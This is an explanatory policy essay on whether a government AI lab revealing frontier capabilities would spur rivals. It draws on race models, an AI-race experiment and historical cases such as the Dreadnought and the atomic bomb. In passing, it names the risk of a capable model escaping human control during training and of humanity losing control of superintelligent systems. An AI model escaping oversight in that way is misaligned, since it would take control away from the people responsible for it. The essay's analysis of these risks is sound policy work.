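# Demonstration effects when a state lab reveals what frontier AI can do

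## What is a demonstration effect, and does any government have a lab that could cause one?

A demonstration effect is a change in what others believe, fund or attempt because they have seen that something works. Suppose a café opens on a street where every landlord assumes a café would fail. Within a month customers queue out of the door each morning, and by the next summer two more cafés have opened. The new owners learned from the queue that the street had customers, without ever seeing the first owner's recipes, accounts or list of suppliers.

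The queue is an existence proof, a result that shows something is possible without showing how to do it. The demonstration effect is whatever other people then do because of that proof. An existence proof can have no effect, for example if nobody nearby can afford a lease. People can also overestimate its effect, since the two newcomers may have signed their leases before the first café opened.

Both ideas carry over to AI. A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in the world at a given date. When a company shows a frontier model doing something no model had done before, competitors learn that it can be done and investors learn that investing in it may pay off, even if the company publishes nothing about how it trained the model. A state lab, as the term is used here, is a laboratory that a government runs or mainly funds and that trains its own AI models. If such a lab revealed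 what its model could do, would others invest and imitate in the same way?

Safety work makes the problem harder, because a state lab would probably publish some of its results as warnings. Its staff would run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. If a model could do it, officials would have good reason to tell the public, but anyone who wanted that capability would also learn that it was achievable.

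A lab can help its rivals in other ways. Published methods show them how the work was done. Staff who leave take know-how to their next employer, including things nobody wrote down. A thief who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) gets the working system. From a demonstration alone, rivals learn only that something can be done and perhaps roughly how well.

### Building a model or testing other people's

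Companies build today's frontier models, and governments mostly watch. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of cognitive work. She takes no position on whether centralising would be wise, but her analysis contains the main reason people give for a government safety programme that trains its own model, which is that some of the worst risks could arise before a model is released. Someone could steal the weights of a model that a company uses only internally, or the developers could misuse it. A capable enough model could escape human control during training. Officials who run the training can see such problems early and stop the training, which they can't do if they may only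 test finished models.

These advocates also make a security argument. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, the policy research organisation, that companies may be unable to keep their model weights from a determined state without government help. She also wants a state project to spend heavily on researching how hard it is to make very capable systems behave as intended. That research is much easier for people who can train, alter and retrain the model.

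The main reason to limit government to testing is independence. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, points out that the heads of AI companies have no democratic mandate and answer to investors, and calls for oversight and regulation that apply to everyone involved. A government with its own frontier model would have to apply those rules to itself. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that people should accept AI outputs on verifiable evidence rather than institutional faith. If a state lab graded its own model, people would have to take much of the result on faith. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that a careless or insecure central project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

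I find no way to settle this disagreement in general, since it turns on how much a tester can see.

Governments would have much less reason to build frontier AI themselves if a company let inspectors watch its training runs, but more reason if it showed inspectors only the finished model.

### Safety first, or first across the line

Proposals for a state lab can have opposite aims. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI before China did. The idea had support in government. According to War on the Rocks, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race in February 2025 as "Manhattan Project 2".

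Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the Commission's call but proposes a quite different project. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of a new model. The project would set risk thresholds in advance and halt when a model crossed one. Its leaders could still give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence showed they could not do it safely.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing because a country that races may lose or set off a war, and humanity may lose control of systems far more intelligent than people. They want the United States to put safety first, both alone and with others. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, demonstrations matter more, because an impressive result might sway an undecided rival, while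 a fully committed one would learn little from it.

The safety-first design would, awkwardly, have the lab collect evidence of dangerous capabilities early and often, and each finding would be a potential existence proof. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (quarterly, for example), whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a specified list. She sets the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for pausing, so that leaders hear of a danger while there is still time to act.

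But those reports would go to the board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to the project's audit and risk teams. Her model for urgent cases is CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to rush intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. None of this requires publication. Rivals can react only to what they hear about, so the demonstration effect of a safety-first lab would depend heavily on a separate decision about what to make public.

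### What the British and American testers do

Britain and the United States have both chosen to test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests companies' models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

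According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed for it in March included spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but not training a model. By June the centre had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

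The centre is small and, by late 2026, unsettled. The Associated Press reported in November that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). It had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

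The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST has since issued the centre's guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but this is advice to developers and does not show what a model can do. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

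Testers can also cause demonstration effects by publishing what they find in a company's model. But the company already knows what it has built and often announces it first, so a tester's report may be more confirmation than news. A state lab would be the first to know and would control the announcement. Critics told the Associated Press they worried that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, and that worry would apply at least as much to a government that had built the model itself.

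### The Genesis Mission

The closest the US government comes to building its own AI models is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. Trump signed the order behind it on 24 November 2025, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The mission connects the department's 17 national laboratories with companies and universities, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department plans a central platform that will use federal scientific data to train foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks, according to the American Institute of Physics.

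In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, and by October it had a first-year total of 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Partners made those commitments before the Genesis Mission had released a model of its own, so they can hardly have been reacting to one. They may have been reacting to what companies' models could already do, or to the government's invitation.

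Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, is counting on a demonstration effect. In February 2026 he acknowledged that many people in AI worry about scaling these systems up quickly, but he expects that showing what AI can do for fusion or quantum computing will persuade the doubters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). He was talking about scientists at home, but foreign governments and rival companies would see the same results.

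The mission's first open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is to be Genesis-Science-1. The department announced it in July 2026 with Arcee AI (2026), a private American company. Arcee will find the computing power, prepare the data, and train and release the model. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply reviewed material, set representative research tasks, design evaluations and check the results. The model should be able to take over unfinished scientific computing work, such as an old Fortran program or an incomplete set of simulations, and carry it through to a report that another researcher can inspect. People will still approve decisions on safety, security and publication.

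By the definition above, Genesis-Science-1 is a borderline case, because a company does the training and the state acts as sponsor, supplier and examiner. It is also still a plan. The Department of Energy set 14 September 2026 as the delivery date for the first batch of material for the later stages of training, and by December there was no public sign of a release.

The plan also does not look like an attempt to reach the frontier. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and cost about $20 million to build, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). The leading companies spend far more, though price is only a rough guide to capability. Genesis-Science-1 might still be the first model to do some specialised scientific task, and a cheap model that did the work of an expensive one would show that the work can be done for less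 money. But the release of Genesis-Science-1 would be hard to treat as a pure demonstration, because Arcee and the department intend to publish the weights and a technical report along with the results.

### No state lab at the frontier

As of December 2026, no state lab is publicly known to have a model near the frontier. State-backed labs have released models, but companies built the most capable ones. A classified programme could exist, but it could have no demonstration effect until somebody revealed it.

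A government could also acquire a frontier lab instead of building one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, might allow Washington to combine frontier development into a single project. Lawyers dispute whether it could do so without Congress or the courts. A lab created that way would start with models whose abilities were already publicly known, so only its later results would be new to the world.

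No one has yet seen how the world reacts when a government lab announces a new frontier capability. The evidence has to come from comparable cases: weapons and satellites that governments revealed, the rush that followed ChatGPT, and the response in 2026 to published warnings about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. None of these cases involves AI built by a government, since companies built both ChatGPT and Claude Mythos.

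## How does learning that something is possible change what rivals do?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that no single piece of information about atomic weapons is larger than the fact that they exist. If he was right, a government that keeps its designs secret but shows its results has already given rivals the largest piece of information it has.

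The remark can't hold equally for everyone. A government that had never doubted the bomb would work learned little when it did, and one without the money or physicists to build its own could do little with the news. So the effect on a rival depends on what it already believed, how much it values the goal and what resources an attempt would take. A simple model from decision theory separates these three factors.

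### The threshold for joining in

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to start a project. Let p be its belief, between 0 and 1, that the goal is feasible at all. Let s be its chance of success if the goal is feasible, V the value of the prize and C the cost of trying. The rival invests if

p × s × V > C,

which is the same as saying that p must exceed C / (s × V). If the prize is worth 100, the cost is 30 and the chance of success is one half, the threshold for p is 30 / 50, or 0.6. A rival that thinks the goal 60% likely to be feasible is on the fence.

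When a lab reports that a capability works, the report changes a rival's belief by an amount that depends on the ratio between how likely the report is if the capability is real and how likely it is if it isn't. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If the lab would publish the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3. For a stricter lab that would publish 95% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the ratio is 19.

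Suppose a rival puts the probability that the goal is feasible at p = 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 0.43, and the rival stays out. A report with a ratio of 19 raises them to 19 to 4, or a probability of 0.83, and the rival invests. This rival breaks even at a ratio of 6.

| Belief before | Ratio of the report | Value of the prize | Belief after | Expected gain from investing | What the rival does |
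|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no report | 100 | 0.20 | −20 | stays out |
| 0.2 | 3 | 100 | 0.43 | −9 | stays out |
| 0.2 | 19 | 100 | 0.83 | +11 | invests |
| 0.8 | no report | 100 | 0.80 | +10 | invests |
| 0.8 | 19 | 100 | 0.99 | +19 | invests, as it would have anyway |
| 0.2 | 19 | 50 | 0.83 | −9 | stays out |
| 0.8 | 19 | 50 | 0.99 | −5 | drops out |

In the last two rows, the rival also learns from the report that somebody else has got there first, and second place is worth only 50. Even a rival certain that success is possible in principle would expect 0.5 × 50 = 25 from a project that costs 30, so no report, however credible, would lead a rival to start one.

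### Doubters, believers and runners-up

A demonstration changes the decisions of doubters. The rival that started at 0.8 would have invested without the report, so the report would have no effect on its decision, even though an observer would see an announcement followed by an investment. Likewise, the demonstrations of the atomic bomb and ChatGPT caused less of the rush that followed if many of the rivals watching were already believers.

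The model understates the effect on believers because it allows only a yes-or-no decision. The report nearly doubles the believer's expected gain, from 10 to 19. A real company or ministry might respond by bringing the project forward or asking for a larger budget, and a finance director who had been blocking the money might release it.

A lab's credibility affects the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the lab is to announce a capability when it has one with how likely it is to do so when it doesn't. A state lab that announced breakthroughs to impress its neighbours would soon have a ratio near 1, and rivals would rightly ignore its announcements. A lab known for careful evaluations would have a high ratio. But the care that makes its safety warnings believable also makes them stronger evidence to rivals that a capability is possible, which is a problem for anyone who wants a state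 lab to be both trusted and harmless.

Independent confirmation from outside the lab strengthens the effect. Two such reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which raises the doubter's probability from 0.2 to 0.69, above the threshold. If the second tester only repeats what the lab told it, its report adds almost nothing.

A report can also change the other quantities in the inequality. If it reveals that the work cost half what everyone assumed, C falls to 15 and the threshold drops to 0.3, so even the weak report, which left the doubter at 0.43, is enough for the doubter to enter. If it shows which general approach worked, s also rises because the rival avoids dead ends. Such a report conveys some of the method, so its effect is no longer that of a pure existence proof.

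All this assumes that the rival already had the goal in mind. A rival that had never considered the goal has no p to update, and the report may influence it mainly by introducing the idea.

When the rivals are governments, the value of second place is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. In a patent race the runner-up may get nothing. A country that wants a hacking tool for its own defence loses much less by arriving second, and it might want the tool more urgently once an adversary has one, which would put V above 100 rather than at 50. A race for a decisive military advantage would be more like the patent race. People who disagree about whether demonstrations speed up AI competition are often implicitly disagreeing about this number.

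### When a rival's success shows how hard the task is

Economists studied a version of this problem well before modern AI. In most of their early models of research races, each firm knew how difficult its task was, so seeing a rival pull ahead could only discourage it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) changed that by assuming that firms are unsure of the hazard rate, the chance of a breakthrough in any given period. The race in Choi's model has an intermediate stage, and each firm can see when the other has passed it.

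Choi found that a firm should be ambivalent about a rival's success. One effect is always bad for the firm, because the rival is now ahead and the firm is less likely to win. But the success may also mean that the project is easier than the firm feared, so it should expect to need less time. Choi sums up this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can outweigh the other.

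In the worked example, the doubter's belief after the strong report is 0.83, and it will invest only if second place is worth at least 73. The believer's belief is now 0.99, and it will keep investing if second place is worth more than 61. If second place is worth 65, the believer therefore stays in the race after the report, but the doubter still doesn't join.

Choi's model comes closest of the race models to a pure demonstration, because the rival learns that somebody has succeeded but must still do the work. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, by Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), covers the period before anyone succeeds. Its firms also don't know how easy the innovation is, and as time passes without a breakthrough they grow more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race. A late demonstration can renew the efforts of firms that were about to leave.

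How a firm reacts to falling behind also matters. In older models, laggards tended to give up. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, traced part of this result to an assumption made for mathematical convenience, that a firm's past research does not affect its current chance of success. When he let knowledge accumulate, he found conditions under which the firm that is behind works to catch up. Discouragement is therefore only one possible outcome and cannot be counted on to cancel the demonstration effect.

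Unlike in Choi's model, firms in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) can hide a success. Two firms work on a two-stage project without knowing whether the first stage is possible. If it is, breakthroughs arrive at a known average rate. Each firm pays continuously to work on that stage and can quit for good at any time without the other noticing. A firm that solves the first stage chooses whether to announce it. If it announces first, it collects a reward for the intermediate invention, but its rival gets the solution and both start on the second stage together. If it keeps quiet, it works on the second stage alone but risks sharing the credit.

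Silence is itself evidence in this model. Let α be the firms' starting belief that the first stage is possible and H the breakthrough rate if it is. While both firms are still announcing every success, a firm that has heard and found nothing by time t believes in the first stage with probability

α e^(−2Ht) / (α e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The 2 is there because two firms have now searched and failed. This is the same update as in the worked example, except that the ratio is below 1 and shrinks over time.

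Song and Zhao prove that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium (a pattern in which both firms follow the same rule and neither gains by departing from it). A firm that succeeds early announces it, a firm that succeeds later keeps it secret, and a firm that has found nothing by a still later date gives up. In one of their numerical cases, the firms start out 80% confident. They announce any success before time 0.103, hide any success between 0.103 and 0.294, and quit at 0.294 if they still have none. Firms hide later successes because of the demonstration effect, since an announcement close to the quitting date would persuade a rival that was about to quit to continue.

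A company can hide a late success and let its competitors give up hope, but a state lab with a duty to warn the public would have to announce it, even if rivals who doubted the task was possible were about to stop. Song and Zhao's result applies only partly here, because an announcement in their model reveals the solution as well as the success. A rival that saw only a demonstration would be sure the task was possible but would still have to solve it while behind, as in the situation Choi describes.

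Song and Zhao also describe Choi as showing that an early success always benefits the opponent. Choi's own summary is more guarded, because it also includes the opponent's loss from being behind.

### What rivals do once they are all in the race

A rival already committed to the race can still respond to a demonstration by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

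A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" compares three states of knowledge in a race among n teams. In the first, nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, the maximum ability. Each extra win is worth the safety level times e, the team's enmity toward its rivals. The cut also adds danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(en), capped at 1.

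In the second case, each team knows its own ability but not the others'. Strong teams expect to win even if they are careful, so only weak teams take risks, and the race is dangerous mainly when every team is weak.

In the third case, every team knows every team's ability. The runner-up could overtake the leader if its safety were lower by the size of the gap in ability. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead in ability divided by e, the level of enmity. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of disaster. If it is 1 or more ahead, it can be completely safe.

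For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, these formulas give a zero chance of disaster when neither team knows its own or the other's ability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both abilities are public. If enmity falls to one half and μ to 1.5, the chance with public knowledge drops to 30% and the other two stay the same. Ignorance is always safest in the model. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the level of enmity and how much ability matters.

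Armstrong and colleagues defend the ignorance case, though it sounds artificial. They point out that organisations know their resources quite well but don't know how hard AI is or which route leads there, so in effect they don't know their own ability to build it. If that is right, a public demonstration could move every team out of the safest case at once, since each would learn something about how far its own resources might take it. This extends their argument, and a team that learns AI can be built may still be far from knowing how good it is at building it.

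Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, took up the same problem for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Their main objection to the earlier model is that its top scorer always wins, as if research involved no luck. In theirs, each state has a performance level k, again its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

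e^(m k₁) / (e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant. The number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how far a small lead counts. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

They find that revealing each side's capability has two opposite effects. States compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the weaker one has little chance of winning, but they cut safety to get ahead if they turn out to be close. On balance, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, whose model is the extreme case in which the decisiveness parameter, m, is infinite.

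The effect of a demonstration therefore depends heavily on how much luck is involved in frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one. Reproducing a demonstrated capability is probably more like building on an existing technology than discovering the capability was. A demonstration could then make the race more decisive while also revealing who is ahead, a combination that is dangerous in their model. They don't derive this result themselves, and someone who thinks AI progress still depends heavily on lucky ideas would draw the opposite conclusion.

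*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also considers the distance between rivals, in a model of when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap between the two states lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. By this account, a state lab that revealed a long lead would add most to the danger if its rival was bitterly hostile.

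In two papers from 2026, by contrast, secrecy keeps the race going. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology. The risk of a disaster that ruins both rises with the level the leader has reached. Either firm can stop permanently, and once the risk is high enough, each would want to stop if the other did too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain.

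Even there, faster detection does not always help. When a firm can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself. At middling levels of trust, this waiting can prevent an early halt that would otherwise have held. Detection has to become faster still before it helps again.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms can speed up, slow down and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. The firms can sustain a shared slowdown when the risk is high enough. This is harder if a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other side can respond.

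These results conflict less than they appear to. Armstrong and colleagues ask what a team does when it learns how strong its rivals are, in a race where each team picks its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh ask what firms do when they can watch each other over time and react. A state lab that promptly published its capabilities would show rivals how strong it is and let them track its progress. If a slowdown isn't an option, the first effect probably matters more. If governments are trying to maintain a slowdown, prompt publication could help them. All of these results are theorems about simple games, and nobody has measured μ, m or e for an actual AI race.

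### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in such a race. The experiment recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved the player one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points within the round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

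The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe then risked losing all their earnings from the task. The probability of this was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

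The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, after excluding dropouts and those who failed comprehension tests. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Choosing Unsafe that often at the 90% setting may not be reckless, because in a nine-round race one Unsafe choice beats an opponent who always plays Safe and carries only a 10% chance of losing the winnings.

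The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. The experimenters expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't.

The finding in the title comes from analyses they devised afterwards. The clearest pattern in those analyses was imitation. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played it, depending on the statistical model. In the type of model they had registered, the effect was weaker and just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

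The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's fullest model, each extra step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only where both players had just played Safe. The coefficient was statistically significant at the 5% level in one of the four specifications that included race position, and it had the opposite sign in the two simpler ones. The researchers acknowledge that these analyses are exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect.

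The experiment is also a limited guide to how states would behave, because it tested individuals who had two minutes per decision and at most £5 in bonuses at stake, while governments have budgets, advisers and elections. The danger in the game fell only on the winner, whereas the AI dangers people worry about would fall on bystanders too, and it's not obvious whether that would make governments more or less careful.

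The experiment's information design matters even more for the question of demonstrations. Players always saw both positions, and every choice moved them forward by a known amount, so they had no doubt about whether the technology was possible that a demonstration could resolve. They also could not decline to race. The experiment therefore has no counterpart to the doubter at p = 0.2, whose decision a state lab's announcement would be most likely to change.

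## What happened when governments revealed the Dreadnought, the atomic bomb and Sputnik?

Governments often show their rivals a new weapon on purpose. Military strength is hard to judge from outside, as Montgomery (2019) points out, so a state that wants to deter a rival or reassure an ally may have to demonstrate what its forces can do. The rival also learns that the weapon is possible and perhaps worth having.

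The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "demonstration point" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) for the moment when other states see that an innovation works. This can come long after the invention. Several navies had aircraft carriers in the 1920s, but only the Pacific battles of 1941 and 1942 showed what a fleet organised around them could do.

Horowitz's theory is mostly about what happens after states have seen an innovation. He argues that its spread then depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Albert Chavez describes the main cases in his review of the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly. Aircraft carriers are expensive and need a new kind of navy, so most naval powers gave up on them, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to sink them. Nuclear weapons cost even more but require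 little reorganisation. Even so, many states that could have built them chose an American alliance instead.

A demonstration can therefore lead rivals to copy a weapon, counter it, seek an ally or do nothing. In the MIT lecture slides *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) classifies nuclear weapons as spreading at medium speed, chemical weapons quickly and carrier warfare slowly. Lin-Greenberg also notes that Horowitz's theory covers only the supply side and leaves out why states want an innovation. Horowitz explains the cost and the chance of success in the previous section's investment threshold, but says less about whether a rival believes the goal is feasible and how much it values reaching it.

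A demonstration is most likely to change those two quantities. To see how much they changed, we need to ask of each case what the government revealed, what its rivals already knew, what they then spent or built, and how long they took to match it.

### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

The Royal Navy laid the keel of HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and commissioned the ship in December 1906. A typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and no medium guns to complicate the aiming (Abbatiello 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*). Its turbine engines, the first in any battleship, let it hold almost 21 knots, while older ships managed 15 to 18 and risked breaking down if they stayed at full speed.

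Rival navies already knew the idea of an all-big-gun battleship. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicised it in 1903, and the British Admiralty had learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning such ships. Congress authorised two in March 1905, seven months before work on Dreadnought began. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted Britain to build one first. Dreadnought proved that turbines suited a battleship and that a yard could finish one in little more than a year, but anyone who followed naval design would have expected some navy to build an all-big-gun ship soon.

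Germany's response to the Dreadnought continued a naval expansion that began before 1906. Germany had been enlarging its navy under laws of 1898 and 1900, with the aim of reaching two capital ships for every three British ones. According to the historian Lambi, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, announced as early as 1901–02 that he would seek a new law. In February 1905 his office settled on a request for six large cruisers, and it was already aiming for three large ships a year. The 1906 Navy Bill committed the government to that rate, including ships of the new type, and the 1908 bill raised it to four (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*).

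Dreadnought therefore had little to do with Germany's decision to build three large ships a year, but it did change the type of ship and the cost. In *England and the German Fleet*, an extract from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) complained that the British had forced the extra expense of dreadnoughts on Germany and every other navy. The ships were too big for the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea, and the Reichstag had to pay to enlarge it. Tirpitz was defending his own record after a lost war and blamed Britain for nearly everything, but Lambi's dates support him on this point.

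The faster building rate of 1908 is harder to explain. Tirpitz attributed it to a shorter service life for German battleships, which meant replacing them sooner, and to Reichstag parties that competed to champion the change. He also admitted that dreadnoughts had shaken confidence in older ships, which must have made early replacement easier to win support for.

The new ship also reduced the value of the fleet Britain already had. Critics accused Fisher of throwing away a large lead in older battleships, and Horowitz agrees that the change helped Germany, which had fewer old battleships to replace. This effect didn't depend on anyone learning that the ship was feasible. A demonstration can draw in a challenger by making the leader's existing advantage worth less.

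Germany's first dreadnought, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, and the first two American ships followed early in 1910. Each country had matched the British ship in about three years. But Germany did not finish widening its canal until the summer of 1914, and it never matched the British in numbers. Britain entered the war with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, by Abbatiello's count. Bönker's count, which includes ships still under construction, is 45 to 26. Both counts give Britain a lead of about 1.7 to 1, larger than the 1.5 to 1 Tirpitz had aimed for.

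German secrecy caused as much alarm as Britain's unveiling of the Dreadnought. In 1909 many in Britain suspected that Germany was building warships faster than it admitted, and the government ended up ordering eight capital ships in one year. Bönker places the start of the open race in these years, while Abbatiello dates it to 1906. Many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that the German race was central to British policy, so any estimate of the Dreadnought's effects must be rough.

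### Before Hiroshima

Wiener used the atomic bomb as his example, and in this case rivals didn't know whether one could be built in any useful time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) shows how far apart the early estimates were. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, at 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector around it. Less than a year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated a pound or two. A British committee reported in 1941 that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much.

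Ord compares a government deciding whether to build an atomic bomb to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays and only a high enough bid wins. If the government spends too little, it loses the money and gets no weapon. He calls the bomb's feasibility a single bit of information and one of the most important secrets of the war, because a government that learned it would know that it could get the bomb by spending enough.

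Soviet nuclear research began before the United States revealed the atomic bomb. Otto Hahn had published the discovery of fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, and in April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published evidence that it could produce a chain reaction. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme that year. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* called for work on the military uses of atomic energy, based on recent papers, most of them foreign. Then Germany invaded, and the Soviet government gave the work a much lower priority.

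Soviet spies soon supplied better information. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of that year's British report. By early 1942 Moscow had heard from several sources that the Americans, the British and the Germans were working on a bomb.

The physicist Georgy Flerov reached part of the same conclusion without any spies. He had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and was now serving in the Soviet forces. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary note on Flerov, he noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and that their governments had classified the research, so he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to restart its own work. According to the Nuclear Museum's biography of Flerov, he had already made that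 case to colleagues at a seminar in Kazan, and he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet programme, about how a bomb might work.

Silence was informative because American physicists had published freely until shortly before. In Song and Zhao's model, a rival's silence makes a firm more pessimistic, but Flerov drew the opposite conclusion from a sudden stop. Physicists who had left for radar work would also have stopped publishing, so his evidence was not conclusive. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but American physicists only began withholding papers that year, and the date of Flerov's letter makes 1942 more likely. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way to avoid giving this clue.

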